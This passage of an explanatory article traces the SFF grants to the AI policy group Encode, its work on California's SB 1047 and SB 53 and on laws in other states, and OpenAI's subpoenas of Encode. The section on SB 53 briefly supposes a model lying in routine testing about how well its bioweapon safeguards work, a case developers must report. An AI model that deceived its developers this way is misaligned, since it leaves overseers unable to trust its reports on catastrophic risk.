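The critics had a stronger case about the network around the bill. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended money from Tallinn for two of the three co-sponsors, and another $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, another part of that network, also gave to Encode. Even a small grant can bring a group introductions and a better chance of larger grants later. Alexander's joke that Economic Security California Action wasn't part of "our conspiracy" suggests that he saw the other two co-sponsors as part of the same circle.

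A lawmaker who heard from both groups could reasonably want to know that they shared a donor, because their support was less independent than it looked. But a group can belong to a network without taking orders from it. The same SFF round recommended $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, more than ten times Encode's amount. That think tank had published an article arguing that California's push to regulate AI went too far.

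## 2025 and 2026: a larger grant, new state laws and new scrutiny

By the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its second grant, in 2025, Encode Justice had dropped "Justice" from its name and could receive the money directly. SFF listed Encode AI Corporation as both the grantee and the receiving charity, in place of the March On Foundation.

Encode had also changed how it worked. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that unpaid school and college volunteers could produce a burst of calls to Congress, but that their work was hard to turn into political results. Encode now relies on a small professional staff, who bring together organisations that already care about an issue. In October 2025 it had three full-time employees (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Revanur was not one of them, because she was still at college. Scott Alexander's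 description of a youth movement with about a thousand members therefore fits the Encode of 2024 better than the one that received the larger grant.

### How the round arrived at $516,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $516,000 for Encode's general support. Almost all of it came from the Freedom Track:

| Source of the recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
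|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $0 | $12,000 |
| Freedom Track | $21,000 | $504,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $29,000 | $0 |
| Total for Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Part of the total advanced as a Speculation Grant | $10,000 | $234,000 |
| Encode's share of the whole round | 0.26% | 1.5% |

The total was about ten times the 2024 sum, in a round that had grown from $19.01 million to $34.33 million. The Freedom Track had grown much faster than the rest. Its three Recommenders directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. If Encode had kept its 2024 share of the track's money, it would have received about $89,000. At least one of the three Recommenders had probably become much keener on Encode, which would explain the other $415,000 or so. Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, and SFF does not show where he did.

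SFF gave no reasons for the grant. Zvi Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track again, with Nell Watson and an anonymous third Recommender. He strongly defended Encode in public later that year, but the published figures combine the three Recommenders, so they do not show who chose the grant. Some Recommenders publicly disowned two other grants in the round, but none did so with this one.

The zero from the Synthetic Mean Recommender may not reflect a fall in Encode's general popularity, even though the same feature had supplied most of its money in 2024. Once the Freedom Track had given Encode half a million dollars, the next dollar would have looked less useful to everyone, and the simulated evaluator would have allocated its money to better uses elsewhere.

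SFF also simulated larger budgets for the round. According to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), Encode would have received $50,000 more if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $170,000 more if it had been $15 million larger. Both increases are about 1% of the added money, slightly less than Encode's share of the actual round. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $840,000 more from the extra $15 million.

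Encode's advance, or Speculation Grant, was $234,000, which left $282,000 to pay. Only seven applicants in the table had larger advances, whereas in 2024 Encode's was among the smallest. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the results, it reported that only about $50,000 of such advances was still unpaid, excluding those that depended on matching donations, which Encode's did not. Most of Encode's advance must therefore have been paid by then. Encode's *Donate* page now names SFF as a funder, which the group's earlier list did not.

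The grant was no longer small for the recipient. It came to $172,000 for each of three full-time employees, so people could have lost their jobs if SFF had withdrawn its support. Calling the grant small is therefore no longer a good answer to people who worry about Tallinn's influence, though this does not show that he asked for anything in return.

### No listed grant in 2026

As of mid-November 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list includes the 2026 Main Round but no grant to Encode in that round, though SFF warns that recent recommendations may be missing. SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million in the round, more than twice the top of its estimate, so a general shortage of money probably doesn't explain the absence. Encode may not have applied, or the Recommenders may have preferred other groups, but SFF gives no reason. SFF also planned three other themed rounds for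 the year.

Like Encode, three other campaigning groups had grants in 2025 but have none in the 2026 Main Round: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Institute. SFF still supported advocacy in that round, recommending about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

Encode's staff grew anyway, and its website listed ten people in August 2026. Some of their pay may still have come from the 2025 grant, but a group that depended entirely on SFF would more likely have shrunk.

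### SB 53

In 2025 Encode co-sponsored SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a California law on the most advanced AI models. The other co-sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which had also backed SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, a policy group. SFF's 2025 round supported Encode and the Secure AI Project, just as its 2024 round had supported two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 when SFF recommended $383,000, and it would have kept the larger sum. That $520,000 and Encode's grant total about $1.04 million, though both grants were for general support.

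Fei-Fei Li, whose article had helped the first bill's opponents, was one of three leaders of the working group that Newsom set up after his veto. The group reported in June 2025, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on its advice. Encode (2025) presented the new version as a way to write into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office in the weeks before Newsom's decision, the bill requires large developers to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These incidents include some cases of deception by an AI system. For example, a developer might find in routine testing that a model had lied about how well its safeguards against helping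 build a bioweapon were working. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The bill also protects employees who reveal serious dangers and sets up CalCompute, the public computing cluster that had been part of SB 1047.

SB 53 is much milder than its predecessor. It doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or an outside audit, and it creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes. The attorney general can seek penalties only for breaches of the act itself. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the co-sponsors had to bargain away the audits, which she considered central to the original bill. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, a year after the veto.

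She also says that Encode, as a co-sponsor, took part in many of the negotiations over the text of both California bills. Despite industry pressure, she says, advocates kept SB 53's coverage of models that a company uses internally but does not release, so that employees can report risks from those models to the state through a secure channel. Nobody outside the negotiations has confirmed how much of this was Encode's doing. She acknowledges that events helped, including the working group's report and growing alarm about new AI models, and says SB 53 was not a victory "against all odds". She also argues that the campaign for SB 1047 had prepared the legislature for SB 53.

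SB 53's 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic asked for in 2024, and the bill's emphasis on published plans is close to what the company wanted then. A reader suspicious of Tallinn's investment in Anthropic could point to these similarities. But the bill followed the governor's working group, and Encode later supported stricter laws in other states, which would also bind Anthropic.

### Other states and Congress

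New York's RAISE Act was the first of these. Encode says on its website that it helped pass the act, and that the act requires leading developers to disclose their safety measures and report critical incidents within 72 hours. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California had dropped. Encode says it also helped with this law and appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed it.

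These claims come from Encode, which has a strong incentive to make them. A place at a signing ceremony is some evidence that a governor valued a group's help, but it does not show that the bill would have failed without that help.

Congress can override the state laws that Encode supports, which is known as pre-emption. In 2025 a Senate budget bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Encode organised five open letters against the ban in a month and a half, with support from more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The ban failed before SB 53's new text was announced in July.

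In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur called the latest attempt to preempt state laws Encode's "third preemption rodeo". Her colleague Adam Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies, including religious and family conservatives, musicians worried about cloned voices, and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. Revanur acknowledged that these allies are easier to unite against a proposal than behind one.

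Many of these allies do not share Tallinn's fear of human extinction, so his money can't easily explain the whole coalition. The other side also has far more to spend. Leading the Future, a political fund that mostly opposes AI regulation, had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterm elections, about 240 times SFF's 2025 grant to Encode. Anthropic backs a rival fund.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI demanded to see Encode's funding records during the last weeks of the SB 53 campaign. The demand arose from a separate dispute, in which Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing it over its plan to become a more conventional company. Early in 2025 Encode had filed an amicus brief, a statement to the court from an outsider to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments against the plan.

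*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served subpoenas demanding documents, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin kept most of the story private until Newsom had signed SB 53, to avoid distracting from the bill, and then published it on X on 10 October.

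OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied the same day and posted the nine requests, which Mowshowitz transcribed in *OpenAI #15*. They asked for:

- documents on any part Musk had played in founding Encode, any money from him, and any role he had in an open letter to OpenAI
- communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and evidence of any coordination with them
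- records showing every one of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates
- everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and attempts to buy the company
- everything it had about SB 53

Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53, and had never spoken to the group. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics. He could accept that OpenAI might have asked about Musk and Encode's funders in good faith, but he objected to its demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about a bill still under debate.

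Kwon called the subpoena a routine step after an outside group had joined a court case. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He said it was standard to request "all" documents because lawyers on both sides then negotiate a narrower request. He added that the law firm's agents had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery.

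He also said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only suggested ways to bring it into line with other rules. But Goldman describes a letter to Newsom's office in which OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had signed the European code, so the change could have excused it from much of the law. Most people would say that goes beyond bringing SB 53 into line with other rules.

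OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups that had questioned its restructuring, and outside opinion was mostly unfavourable. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called such broad demands "really oppressive" when aimed at small charities (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". In August a judge in the Musk case said that, "having seen the scope of the discovery", the court was reconsidering whether to allow one line of OpenAI's inquiries.

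OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk, because it was defending itself against him and had accused him of harassment in its own legal claims. However, its request for every document about SB 53 went well beyond that, and Kwon's point about standard language does not fully answer the complaint. A group with three employees may have to hire lawyers before anyone agrees to narrow the request. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

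In the end, Encode did not hand over any documents. Calvin says Encode sent an objection and never heard back, while Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges. They agree that Encode refused some of the requests. In October Kwon wrote that the period for collecting evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

Revanur later posted a conciliatory statement saying it had been reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion. She told 80,000 Hours that she wanted to protect future cooperation, and that relations had since improved. OpenAI went on to support the Illinois audit bill.

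### Tallinn's place in the dispute

Neither Tallinn nor SFF appears in the nine requests or in the replies from Kwon that Mowshowitz reproduces, but the request for all funders would have covered SFF's grants. OpenAI could have found the $50,000 grant on SFF's website without a subpoena. The "SFF" that some reports say received a subpoena is the San Francisco Foundation, an unrelated charity.

OpenAI's theory fits Tallinn better than Musk. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. There is no sign that Musk funded Encode, but Tallinn did, and he had a stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Of the seven groups, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had also received SFF grants funded by Tallinn,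 as had the Future of Life Institute some years earlier.

A shared donor does not prove a joint plan, though. Many people in AI safety opposed OpenAI's restructuring for their own reasons, and no published evidence links Tallinn to Encode's brief or to its work on SB 53.

Mowshowitz's post is the fullest record of the exchange, but he was hardly neutral. He had been a Recommender in the round that funded Encode, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists an unconditional $200,000 gift from Tallinn to him in 2024. He mentions neither fact in the post. This is a reason to discount his harsh verdict on OpenAI, but it matters little for the text of the requests, which Kwon himself published.

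### Criticism and Encode's rule on donors

Kwon was partly right about disclosure. Encode names SFF and six other institutional funders on its website but gives no amounts or dates. The public knows the size of Tallinn's two grants because SFF publishes its recommendations.

Other attacks on AI safety funding in this period had less to do with Encode. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from June 2026, accused donors linked to effective altruism of building a fake grassroots movement to win over conservatives. The article's target was Humans First, a group founded by two employees of the Center for AI Safety. Its main figure is the more than $12 million that the Center received from Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker. The article does not mention Encode, Tallinn or SFF.

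Encode says it has a "strict policy" of refusing money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It accepts donations from ordinary employees of those companies and says it has received some from employees at every one.

The policy as written allows Tallinn's money. He is a private donor from Estonia, not a foreign government, and his known link to Anthropic is as an investor, a category the policy does not mention.

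It is harder to say whether the policy should cover major investors. The policy is sensible if its aim is to keep out people who run AI companies and lobby for them. But if the aim is to avoid donors who could profit from the laws Encode supports, it has a large gap, because an early investor may have more at stake than many executives. Employees often own shares in their companies too, so Encode seems to have based its policy on control of a company rather than a financial interest in it. If the ban had extended to major investors, Encode would have had to turn down both of its SFF grants.
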